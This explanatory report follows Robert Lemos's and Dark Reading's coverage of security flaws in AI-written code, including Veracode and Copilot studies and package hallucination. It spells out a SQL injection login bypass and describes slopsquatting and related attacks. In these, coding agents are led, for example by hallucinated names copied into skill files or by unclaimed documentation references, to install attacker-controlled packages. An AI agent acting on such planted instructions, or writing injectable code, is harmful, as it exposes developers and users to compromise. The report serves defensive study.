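# Robert Lemos's reporting on security flaws in AI-generated code and coding assistants

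## Who Robert Lemos is and what he has written about AI-generated code

Robert Lemos is a technology journalist who writes about computer security for Dark Reading, a trade publication for security professionals. His subjects include the security of AI-generated code. This became a practical concern in June 2021, when GitHub released Copilot, a coding assistant that proposes code based on a developer's short description of what the software should do. By that October, researchers at New York University had found exploitable flaws in about 40% of the programs they had Copilot write, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *CCS researchers find Github CoPilot generates vulnerable code 40% of the time* (2021). Security companies and universities have continued to publish similar studies, and the trade press has continued to report on them.

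Dark Reading describes Lemos as a contributing writer and former research engineer who has been a journalist for more than 20 years and analyses data in Python and R. He began covering the internet's darker side for ZDNet in 1997 and later wrote for CNET News.com, according to TechBeacon, another of his outlets. In 2003 his coverage of the Blaster worm, which infected Windows computers around the world that summer, won a Sigma Delta Chi award from the Society of Professional Journalists. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, named him one of its top cybersecurity journalists in 2010 and 2014, according to eWEEK's *Robert Lemos*.

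Much of his work is about how the industry counts and ranks software flaws. His recent projects for Dark Reading include analyses of annual vulnerability trends and of the shortage of security workers. README's *Robert Lemos*, on the website of the security company Synack, includes an article on a halt in the US government's severity ratings for new flaws and another on version 4.0 of CVSS, the industry's standard scale for those ratings. None of the README articles is about AI-written code.

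### A login page that works and is not safe

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary in this field. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a login page. The page has to take a user name and a password, scramble the password into a code called a hash, and look for a matching account in a database. Databases take their instructions in a language called SQL, and the assistant might produce a line like this one, simplified:

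```
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND hash = '" + hash + "'"
```

The line inserts whatever the visitor typed into the middle of an instruction. When Maria types her name, the database receives a request for the account whose name is `'maria'` and whose hash matches, and she is logged in. The developer tests a right password and a wrong one, sees the correct result both times, and moves on.

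Now an attacker types `admin' --` as the user name. The quotation mark closes the name early, and in standard SQL two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database ignores. What the database receives is in effect:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' --' AND hash = '...'
```

The password check has gone, and the attacker is logged in as the administrator. Programmers call this SQL injection. It is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use to do what the software should not allow. (An honest user called O'Brien would trip over the same flaw by accident, since the apostrophe breaks the instruction and produces an error.) The repair is short:

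```
db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND hash = ?", (name, hash))
```

Here the command has fixed gaps, and the program sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a value to look up, never as part of the command. Both versions behave identically for Maria, so ordinary testing does not tell them apart.

SQL injection is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry describes a kind of mistake that can occur in different programs, so researchers use the numbers to sort and compare what they find. The same login page could have several other weaknesses from the catalogue. If it repeats the typed name in an error message without cleaning it, an attacker can insert a script that runs in another visitor's browser (cross-site scripting, CWE 80). If it copies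 the name unaltered into its log of failed logins, an attacker can forge lines in that log (log injection, CWE 117). If it protects passwords with an outdated method, it uses an insecure cryptographic algorithm (CWE 327).

Nobody can check every line of code a large company produces for such mistakes by hand. Static analysis automates the search by examining code without running it. For SQL injection, a typical tool traces the visitor's text from the form to the database and warns if the text arrives as part of a command. These tools can flag code that is harmless because a check elsewhere already blocks the bad input. They also miss flaws for which they have no rule, so a login page that allows a million password guesses in a row may well pass a scan for injection.

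The login page also needs a way to hash passwords, and developers rarely write that part from scratch. They usually install a package, which is ready-made code that a program downloads and uses. Packages come from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, where almost anyone can publish. The developer types a short command with the package's name. The command downloads the code from the registry, and the code soon runs on the developer's machine, often with access to their files and passwords. AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker is the first to register an invented name, the attacker controls what the next person to install that package downloads.

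How much of this a human sees depends on the tool. With a 2021-style coding assistant, the developer reads each suggestion and accepts or rejects it. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and installs packages by itself. Lawfare's *When the Vibes Are Off* (2025) describes agents that design a program's structure, find open-source components for it, test the result and fix the errors. In vibe coding, a term that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy popularized in early 2025, a person describes the software they want and accepts the code with little or no review. ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them* notes that this appeals to people because it lets those with limited training build working applications. Such a person would publish a login page after checking only that it lets a user in.

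### The articles and their bylines

One article on AI-written code carries Lemos's confirmed byline, and any account of his views on the subject has to rest on it. Dark Reading has published a good deal more on the same theme by other people, and the pieces are easy to credit to the wrong writer. In order of date:

- **March 2024.** Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface* is by Jai Vijayan. Its claim is that chatbots invent package names often enough, and repeat them often enough, to give attackers a practical opening.
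- **June 2025.** *Generative AI Exacerbates Software Supply Chain Risks* is a contributed opinion piece by Elaine Ly and Georgianna Shea. They argue for stronger transparency requirements, according to GW Engineering (2025), the engineering school where Ly studied.
- **August 2025.** Lemos, in *LLMs’ AI-generated code remains wildly insecure*, reports that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind coding assistants) have become far better at writing code that compiles, meaning code free of basic grammatical errors, while the security of that code has stood still.
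- **November 2025.** OffSeq Threat Radar's *AI-Generated Code Poses Security, Bloat Challenges* (2025) is a catalogue entry for a Dark Reading article of that title and names no author. The claim is that teams without a process for handling AI-written code pile up flaws and future repair work, as vulnerabilities get copied from place to place.
- **July 2026.** Culafi (2026), in *Choose Wisely*, reports that the risk varies widely, and depends more on the software framework a model works with than on the model.

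Two other Dark Reading articles, *AI Code Tools Widely Hallucinate Packages* and *As Coders Adopt AI Agents, Security Pitfalls Lurk in 2026*, have no confirmed author.

### How the August 2025 article is built

Lemos writes that AI-generated code has improved in some ways but is "stagnating" in others, especially security, with Java code the worst case. He supports this with a study of more than 100 models that Veracode, an application security company, published the same week as his article. More than 90% of the code from models released in the previous year compiled without error, compared with less than 20% before June 2023, but only 55% passed a security scan. Jens Wessling, Veracode's chief technology officer, explains the result by saying that models learn from code that people wrote and that "the actual code has security vulnerabilities in it."

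In these opening paragraphs, the study, the numbers and the only person quoted all come from Veracode. According to *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, Veracode's researchers checked the models' output with the firm's own static-analysis product. Veracode sells that kind of checking, so a high failure rate is good for its business. This is a reason to want a second source, but hardly a reason to dismiss the result, and the New York University team had found a similarly bleak figure for Copilot four years earlier.

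The arrangement is common in Dark Reading's coverage, not just in Lemos's articles. Vijayan's March 2024 article rests on research by Lasso Security, which sells protection for language models, and quotes only Bar Lanyado, the Lasso researcher who did the work. Culafi's piece gives an average of 15 vulnerabilities per codebase, the same figure that Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding training and tools, announced from its own research. Vendors have the scanners and staff to run large tests, and they time the results for release as news. A reporter on deadline gets a new figure and an expert, usually one with something to sell, who can explain it.

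Lemos does not argue in the first person, but his opinion shows in his wording, as when he writes that the 55% figure has "stubbornly refused to change." Later reporting has supported that judgement. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, found Veracode's pass rate almost unchanged after a year. In October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, described slow progress, with Claude and GPT-6 in the lead.

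Lemos's opening also lists invented software libraries and the deliberate poisoning of training data among the models' continuing weaknesses, but Veracode's study measured neither. Its coding tasks covered the same four kinds of flaw that the login page above could contain. A blog digest of the full article, *AI generated code remains highly insecure* (2025), shows that Lemos returned to the invented libraries and the danger of attackers publishing malware under those names. According to the digest, the article's practical message is that developers need security checks, repair tools and training alongside their AI tools. That is sensible advice, and it also closely matches what application security companies offer.

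Veracode's 55% pass rate covers only code written where a known flaw could occur, which matters more for interpreting it than who paid for the study. The researchers wrote every task so that a programmer could complete it either securely or insecurely, and they aimed each one at a single known flaw. The login page would be a fair example, because the request is ordinary, the insecure answer works, and the test is which version the model writes. Lemos's opening paragraphs give the number without that condition, and a reader could easily conclude that 45% of all AI-written code is open to attack.

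## How often coding assistants write vulnerable code

In an August 2025 article, Lemos reports Veracode's 55% pass rate and Jens Wessling's explanation that models learn mistakes from human code. Wessling told him that most developers "don't really understand the security ramifications of the decisions they make," so their mistakes stay in published code.

The unsafe login query shows how this could happen. A language model writes code by continuing a text in whatever way its training examples make likely. Code that does not compile rarely becomes an example, because its author fixes it before sharing it. The query that pastes a visitor's name into an SQL command compiles and works, so it can stay in a public project for years alongside safe versions, probably with nothing to mark which is which. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) suggests that models therefore learn to treat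 both versions as legitimate. Most models also train on much the same public code, which would explain why competing companies' models score so alike. Some of that code is deliberately insecure, such as WebGoat, a practice target for people learning about security.

### The 2021 Copilot test

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports the New York University test in which about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable. Using MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, the researchers wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each designed to test whether Copilot would make one particular mistake. Copilot suggested up to 25 ways of finishing each, which produced 1,689 usable programs. One task needed a function that saves a user name and a message with SQL, and 12 of Copilot's 25 versions were open to SQL injection. The researchers checked most of the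 results with CodeQL, GitHub's static-analysis tool, and the rest by hand.

The results varied widely between scenarios. In one C program, all 24 suggestions used memory without checking that the computer had supplied it. In a Python program that had to redirect visitors only to an approved website, none of the 18 suggestions was vulnerable. In the main part of the test, about 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. Copilot also kept proposing outdated ways of hashing passwords, which Pearce and colleagues attributed to old, unmaintained code in the training data. Wessling gave Lemos much the same explanation four years later.

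The 40% rate applies to risky code, which is why the researchers call their scenarios artificial. Suppose an application has 100 functions, and ten of them do something risky, such as querying a database or storing a password. If each of those ten has a 40% chance of being vulnerable, we would expect four vulnerable functions, or 4% of the total. But the chance that all ten are safe is only about 0.6%, assuming the mistakes are independent. So 40% may greatly overstate the share of functions that are vulnerable and greatly understate the share of applications with at least one vulnerable function.

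Another test of Copilot shows how much the choice of tasks matters. It used HumanEval, a set of programming exercises written to test whether code works, and found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of the answers, according to *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022). That test also used a different scanner, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap. The 2% figure isn't a fair rate for real software either, because short exercises rarely involve a database or a login page.

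### Veracode's tests in 2025 and 2026

Veracode ran a similar test on more than 100 models. Each of its 80 tasks is a single function with a piece missing and a comment describing what belongs there. For example, one function opens a database, and the comment describes a query for every column from the `users` table where the `id` matches the one supplied. The instructions do not mention security. The tasks cover four flaws in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination.

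In the 2025 report the models chose the insecure version in 45% of cases. Veracode has repeated the exercise since, and Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) show very little movement:

| Answers that passed the scan | 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 55% | 55% | 56% |
| Python | 62% | 62% | 63% |
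| Java | 28.5% | 29% | 30% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| Insecure cryptography | 86% | 86% | 87% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% |

JavaScript and C# came between Python and Java in 2025, at 57% and 55%.

The overall figure depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose. A test of SQL injection and cryptography alone would have given a pass rate of about 83% in 2025, and a test of cross-site scripting and log injection about 13%. A model can learn to prevent SQL injection by always writing queries with placeholders, which are safe whatever values fill them. Cross-site scripting and log injection are harder to prevent because the programmer has to know which text came from a visitor and needs cleaning. The models saw only one function, and Veracode acknowledges that they could not tell which text that was from it. A human programmer given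 the same function would have had the same trouble.

Wessling's explanation therefore accounts for only part of the 45%. It fits Java better, because programmers were writing Java for servers before SQL injection became a recognised problem, and Veracode's researchers suspect that the training data is full of old, unsafe examples.

Training data also doesn't easily explain the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. In October 2025 Veracode published scores for 20 newer models. GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of the tasks and GPT-5 passed 70%, both records, while the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering passed 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%. The researchers suggested that reasoning before answering works like an internal code review, or that OpenAI had tuned these models on security tasks. Both are guesses, but if either is right, a model can write safer code than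 the average of the code it learned from.

The spring 2026 round focused on Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 5.2. Veracode reported no meaningful gain for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the summer round, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68% and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max lowest at 50%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 beat several Western models.

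Veracode's 56% is weak evidence that security has stalled. Veracode describes it as an average over four rounds and more than 100 models, and because it keeps old results, it will move slowly whatever new models do. The scores of new models are better evidence, and they also look fairly flat, with six of the 11 in the summer round scoring between 50% and 53%. The apparent fall in the top score, from 72% to 68%, means much less because it amounts to about three tasks on an 80-task test. These scores are already out of date, since GPT-6 had joined the leaders by Fadilpašić's October report.

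Veracode's method has two weaknesses. Veracode did not test whether the code worked, so a model could in principle pass by leaving out the dangerous step, though the researchers checked a small sample by hand and found that this almost never happened. The researchers also chose flaws that Veracode's own scanner detects accurately, which makes the results more reliable but leaves out most of what can go wrong in an application.

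Veracode's summer press release recommends two of the company's own products, Veracode Fix and Package Firewall. This commercial interest shows more in the wording than in the data. In the spring update, Veracode generalized its result to claim that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities" when the prompt gives no security guidance. The test cannot support a claim about all AI-generated code because it included only tasks that posed a security risk.

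### From test answers to published flaws

Veracode and the Copilot researchers counted flaws in test answers. Those counts differ from the number of flaws that remain in the software people ship, and from the number that someone later finds, publishes and traces to an AI tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was careful to write in 2024 that models often produce insecure code "under experimental conditions."

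There is little evidence on how often shipped code is vulnerable. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode tested raw models, without the agents, safeguards and human reviewers that might catch a flaw before release. Review can only lower the number of flaws in a given piece of code, but new flaws can appear where the parts of a finished application connect. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) collected Copilot snippets that developers had used in real projects and checked them for every type of CWE weakness. When asked to repair the flawed snippets, Copilot Chat partly succeeded. These snippets are closer to what people ship than invented scenarios are, but such a collection can include only code whose origin somebody recorded, and those developers may not be typical.

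The count of published flaws comes from Vibe Security Radar, a tracker run by a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It covers public advisories, which are notices to users about vulnerabilities in released software. For each advisory, the system finds the change that fixed the flaw and traces the project's history back to the change that introduced it. It then checks that earlier change for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. If it finds one, a language model examines whether the change caused the vulnerability.

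Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the group had confirmed 74 cases by March 2026, of which 14 were critical and 25 high in severity. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. People were using more AI-written code, and Claude Code, the tool that appeared most often in the count, always leaves a signature on its work, so the increase does not show that AI-written code was getting worse.

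Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, thinks the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. Some tools leave no signature, including Copilot when it suggests code as the developer types, and some developers delete the signatures. Zhao cites OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. The project relies heavily on vibe coding, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers had removed most of the traces. The estimate is rough because it rests on projects like this one.

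The method also cannot cover closed-source software or flaws that nobody has published. It needs a public fix to work back from, and only 24% of the advisories had one in late March, according to Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which listed 78 cases by then. It can also include cases wrongly, because the project history can point to the wrong change, and *Vibe Security Radar* warns that its language model may misjudge borderline cases.

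The group detected AI involvement in 74 of the 43,849 advisories it had analysed, or about 0.2%. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao rejected treating that figure as the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI. Many of the remaining advisories may also have involved AI that the researchers could not detect.

The tracker is more useful for showing what kind of flaw gets through. In one OpenClaw vulnerability with Claude Code's signature, the program checked the sender's display name against a list of people allowed to message the agent. Anyone can change their display name, so an attacker could get in by using an approved person's ID as a name. None of Veracode's four flaws, which include SQL injection and cross-site scripting, resembles this one, so code could be free of them and still let an attacker in.

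### The comparison with human programmers

Wessling's explanation, taken literally, implies that models write code about as insecure as the human code they learned from. Veracode did not give the same 80 tasks to programmers, so its 45% failure rate cannot show whether AI code is worse than human code, though many readers will assume it is. The Copilot test also had no human group, and Vibe Security Radar does not compare flaws per line of AI and human code. Two 2022 experiments did include people working without AI, but they reached different conclusions.

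*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), a Stanford University study, gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure, which is arguably the worse result, since a programmer who thinks their code is secure has little reason to check it.

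In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues found almost no added risk from using an assistant. Students who had one made critical security mistakes at a rate at most 10% higher than those who didn't. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without an assistant and asked them to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which small memory mistakes can be dangerous. Everyone had two weeks, a set of basic tests, and permission to use the internet. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 produced code for analysis.

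The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The Stanford participants had tasks such as encrypting a message, where a beginner may not know which method is safe and may easily accept a confident suggestion. Students in the *Lost at C* study wrote a shopping list in C, which requires careful handling of memory, and students make many mistakes with that even without an assistant. The languages differed with the tasks. The Stanford exercises were in Python, JavaScript and C, while *Lost at C* used only C. Both assistants ran on OpenAI's Codex models, but Stanford used codex-davinci-002 and the New York team used code-cushman-001. The Stanford model was the more capable of the two, so a weaker assistant is an unlikely reason for the worse result there. Because the tasks, languages and assistants all differed, nobody can say how much each contributed.

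Sandoval and colleagues also traced the bugs in the assisted group and found that 63% were in code the students had written and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. These figures alone don't show that the assistant was safer than the students, because that also depends on how much of the code each wrote. Testing the model alone can mislead because the students edited some suggestions, rejected others and added errors of their own.

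The abstract of *Lost at C* concludes that using language models "does not introduce new security risks." That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one student assignment, especially since nearly half of those who signed up never produced code that the researchers could analyse. The Stanford result is also hard to apply to professionals using current tools. In both experiments, people received suggestions and decided what to do with them. A coding agent in 2026 may write most of an application before anyone looks at it. A fair comparison with human work would require experienced developers to build the same application with and without the agent.

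## Invented package names and slopsquatting

The invented software libraries (much the same thing as packages) that Lemos mentions in his August 2025 article are a separate danger from insecure code. Researchers have measured fairly well how often models invent library names, but there is much less evidence that criminals exploit these names.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Dark Reading covered a related problem in March 2026, in which models recommend vulnerable versions of real packages because the flaws became public after the models' training data ended.

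A package hallucination is an AI model's reference to a package that does not exist. Slopsquatting means registering such a name so that people or agents who follow the model install the attacker's code. Slashdot's *AI Hallucinations Lead To a New Cyber Threat*, quoting CSO Online, credits the word to Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation. Larson modelled it on typosquatting, an older attack that relies on typing errors. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants the JavaScript package `lodash`, types `lodahs`, and gets whatever an attacker has published under that name. In dependency confusion, which needs no typing error, an attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private one, and the company's install tool fetches the public one.

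An invented package name is harmless at first, because the installation fails and the developer looks for another package. It becomes dangerous if an attacker registers the name and the model then repeats it to someone else, because the installation succeeds. A coding agent that could have recovered from a failed installation by itself no longer gets an error prompting it to do so. Registries offer little protection, since neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

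### How often models invent packages

Most accounts of the problem rely on one study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), in which 16 models wrote 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half the prompts were questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

Code does not reliably show which packages it needs, because the name in the code can differ from the name in the registry. The researchers therefore looked for install commands in each answer, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original task. They compared every name they collected with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

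The models made 2.23 million package references, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. Those references contained 205,474 distinct invented names.

Slashdot's summary incorrectly describes the fake packages as "almost 20% of the samples tested." The 19.7% figure is the share of package references that were invented. If 440,445 references are 19.7% of the total, there were about 2.2 million, or nearly four per code sample. The share of samples with at least one invented package could therefore be well above 20%. It would be about 57% if the mistakes were independent, but they probably cluster on difficult questions, which would lower it. Slashdot also pairs the 19.7% with 205,000, which is the number of distinct invented names.

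The 19.7% rate also depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Thirteen of the 16 were open models, which anyone can download and run, and these invented 21.7% of the packages they named. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of the three at 3.59%, less than a fifth of the overall rate.

An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if a model suggests it again. To measure how often this happens, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name returned in all ten runs, and in 39% it never returned. Restricting the models to their most likely words did not reduce the number of invented names. This suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable output, which would explain why it recurs. The test covered only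 four models and Python code, and it repeated each prompt word for word. Developers phrase their questions differently, so the 43% probably overstates how reliably a name would reach the next person.

The researchers also compared 76,489 invented Python names with real ones by counting the characters someone would have to add, remove or change to reach the nearest real name:

| Changes needed | Share of invented names |
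|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

Most of the names were therefore not simple misspellings. In separate checks on the same list, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had suggested for the wrong language, and only 0.17% were former PyPI packages that were no longer there.

### Rates for newer models

Even the researchers call these models dated. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter account of the work, they explain that they chose the models in early 2024. Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026:

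| Model | Invented share of package references | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The last column shows the share of code samples that contain invented package names. The "one in five code samples" figure is wrongly presented as that share, which is closer to one in 35 for these models. GPT-5.4-mini does well in that column partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

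These rates look similar to those of the commercial models of 2024, and Churilov concludes that the best models have hardly improved. The comparison is loose, though, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements in the answers, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model two follow-up questions. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them. The clearer change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now does about as well as its commercial rivals.

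Small open models still often invent package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight such models on default settings invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One of them, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, produced 100,896 package names, of which 48,330 were fake.

The rate depends on what researchers count as an invented package. That 24.7% would have been 32.3% if the researchers had included modules that come with Python, which nobody needs to download. Churilov had to correct a similar mistake after presenting rates of 4.6% to 6.1% at a conference in October 2026. In November, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and lowered the rates by about a fifth. Many of the names counted as invented were correct references to real packages whose names in code differ from their names in the registry.

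All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products. In the older study, 81% of the distinct names each came from only one model. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a registered package, so slopsquatting is hard to distinguish from typosquatting for the names that matter most. An attacker cannot register all 104, because the registries block some names and organizations own others.

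Less is known about coding agents, which can look up a package before installing it. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* tested agents and found that reasoning and live checks reduced invented package names but did not eliminate them. Churilov did not test agents, and the models in that test predate GPT-6.

### What 30,000 downloads prove

Spracklen and colleagues chose not to publish packages under invented names, even empty ones, because they thought this would mislead people and undermine the registry. Their study therefore cannot show whether anyone would install one. Bar Lanyado, a Lasso Security researcher whose work Vijayan covered for Dark Reading in March 2024, had already published such a package. He put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noticed that they kept recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.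 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered its tool under a slightly different name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

A package's download count doesn't show who fetched it or why. Security scanners and mirrors, which keep copies of a registry, fetch new packages automatically. According to Eriksen in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, this produces 60 to 100 downloads on npm on the first day and then none. Lanyado's package averaged more than 300 downloads a day, so scanners and mirrors probably don't account for most of them. But 30,000 downloads could come from far fewer than 30,000 people, since a company that rebuilds its software automatically may fetch the same package hundreds of times.

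The download count also cannot show that the downloads came from a model's recommendation. SecurityWeek reports that the install command appeared in the instructions for a research project at Alibaba, so anyone following them would have added to the total without asking a chatbot. People could also have guessed the name, because the real install command contains the same two words with different punctuation. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads, and leaves their cause open. The danger is still worth taking seriously, because the experiment shows that an unknown person can publish a package under a name that models recommend and that many machines will install it.

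Lanyado's hallucination rates deserve less weight. Klappholz reports them as 22.2% for GPT-3.5, 24.2% for GPT-4 and 64.5% for Gemini in *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. Spracklen and colleagues quote the two GPT figures the other way round, and they found rates four to six times lower for those two models.

### How one invented name reached 237 repositories

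Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found an invented package name that had spread without any model having to repeat it. A language model had apparently blended the names of two real tools for updating old JavaScript code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, into `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. When Eriksen registered the name on npm on January 14, 2026, instructions to run it were already in 237 repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub.

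Eriksen traced all of them to a single change in one repository, dated October 17, 2025. The change added 47 "agent skills," text files that tell a coding agent how to do a particular job. A language model had written them, apparently without human review. At least two contained a command to download and run `react-codeshift`. About 100 of the later repositories were direct copies. One user put the file into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese.

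The 237 repositories contain copies of a single hallucination, and none of them was a major project. But copying removes the attacker's main difficulty, which is that models may not repeat an invented name. Once the name is in a skill file, every agent that loads the file gets the same wrong instruction, whatever its own model would have suggested.

Eriksen's package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal, and then between one and four a day. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. This is plausible, since an unused package would normally drop to zero, but agents and curious people look the same in the download statistics. The numbers are also small, with only 12 downloads in the five days after the first. Nobody was harmed, and the package is now a safe placeholder.

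### Whether criminals already do this

Documenting a criminal case would require showing that a model invented the name before the attacker registered it, that the package was malicious, and that a victim installed it because the model recommended it. None of the cases reported so far clearly meets all three conditions.

Some headlines suggest attacks that their articles don't document. Klappholz's says that hackers are exploiting hallucinations, but the evidence in the article is Lanyado's harmless test. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names* presents attacks as already happening, but the article reports a warning. The warning came from Sarah Gooding of Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages. Her post *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (2025) helped publicize the term.

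Researchers also carried out the 2026 demonstrations. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one team used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants. In August another team registered a package name that a website's documentation already mentioned, and in less than an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted the team's server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The team found unclaimed references of this kind on 120 web domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. This shows that agents install packages they read about in documentation, though an AI model did not necessarily invent those names. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes a similar unclaimed reference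 in the instructions for a database tool.

Two reports do describe malicious packages. Churchill writes that an engineer at the software firm Softjourn nearly installed malware that a coding agent had recommended under an invented name. The engineer stopped after seeing that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The story is second-hand, and checking it would require the package itself and proof that the model invented the name before anyone published the package. OpenSourceMalware, in notes to a podcast episode, says that a model hallucinated the name of an npm package called Events Channel, which had 168,000 downloads, and that somebody used the name for an attack. The notes include no proof that a model invented the name, and the download count has the same limits as Lanyado's.

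The best evidence comes from Churilov, who checked whether 2,282 invented names had been registered about six months after the models produced them. Somebody had registered 25, or about 1%. Two were empty, Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and npm had removed the remaining one because it carried malware. That malicious package appeared after a model had produced its name, but whoever registered it may have chosen the name for another reason, and nobody has reported a victim. Churilov also had no comparison group of equally plausible names that models do not invent, so it is unclear whether AI suggestions prompted the registrations.

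A formal malware record does not prove that a criminal was involved. According to OpenSourceMalware, researchers seeking rewards accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added between October 2024 and January 2025 to OSV, the public database Churilov used.

Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the test. Attackers may have picked some of these as ordinary typosquats, long before any model recommended them. Churilov calls such names natural targets because the models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware. The danger is smaller for 13 of the 23 because npm has put its own placeholder under each name, so a developer who follows the model's advice will install that instead.

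## What developers and security teams were advised to do

In Lemos's August 2025 article, Veracode's Jens Wessling warns that language models give nobody "a free pass" on security work. The digest *AI generated code remains highly insecure* does not say who gave the article's other advice. According to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code*, Veracode's own, more specific recommendations from the same study include static analysis, AI tools that help repair flaws, automatic enforcement of coding rules on agents, and software composition analysis, which checks a program's packages for known vulnerabilities.

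That list leaves gaps, especially on coding agents. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* fills many of them. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security.

| Where the advice applies | Veracode, Lemos's source | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | – | Show the agent only the files it needs, and guard its standing instructions |
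| Generated code | Static analysis, AI-assisted repairs, training | A named person reviews and approves every change |
| Packages | Scan for known vulnerabilities | Check new packages, keep an approved list, fix the versions |
| Agent permissions | Enforce coding rules automatically | Isolate the agent and limit its commands, network access and passwords |

OffSeq Threat Radar's entry on Dark Reading's November 2025 article includes a longer list of advice. OffSeq labels the list "AI-suggested," so it shouldn't be attributed to Dark Reading.

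### Asking for secure code

The easiest measure is to ask the model for secure code. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding Security Risks in AI-Generated Code*, Andrew Stiefel of the security company Endor Labs recommends training developers to write specific instructions. For example, "use placeholders in every SQL query" makes the model more likely to write the safe version of the login query.

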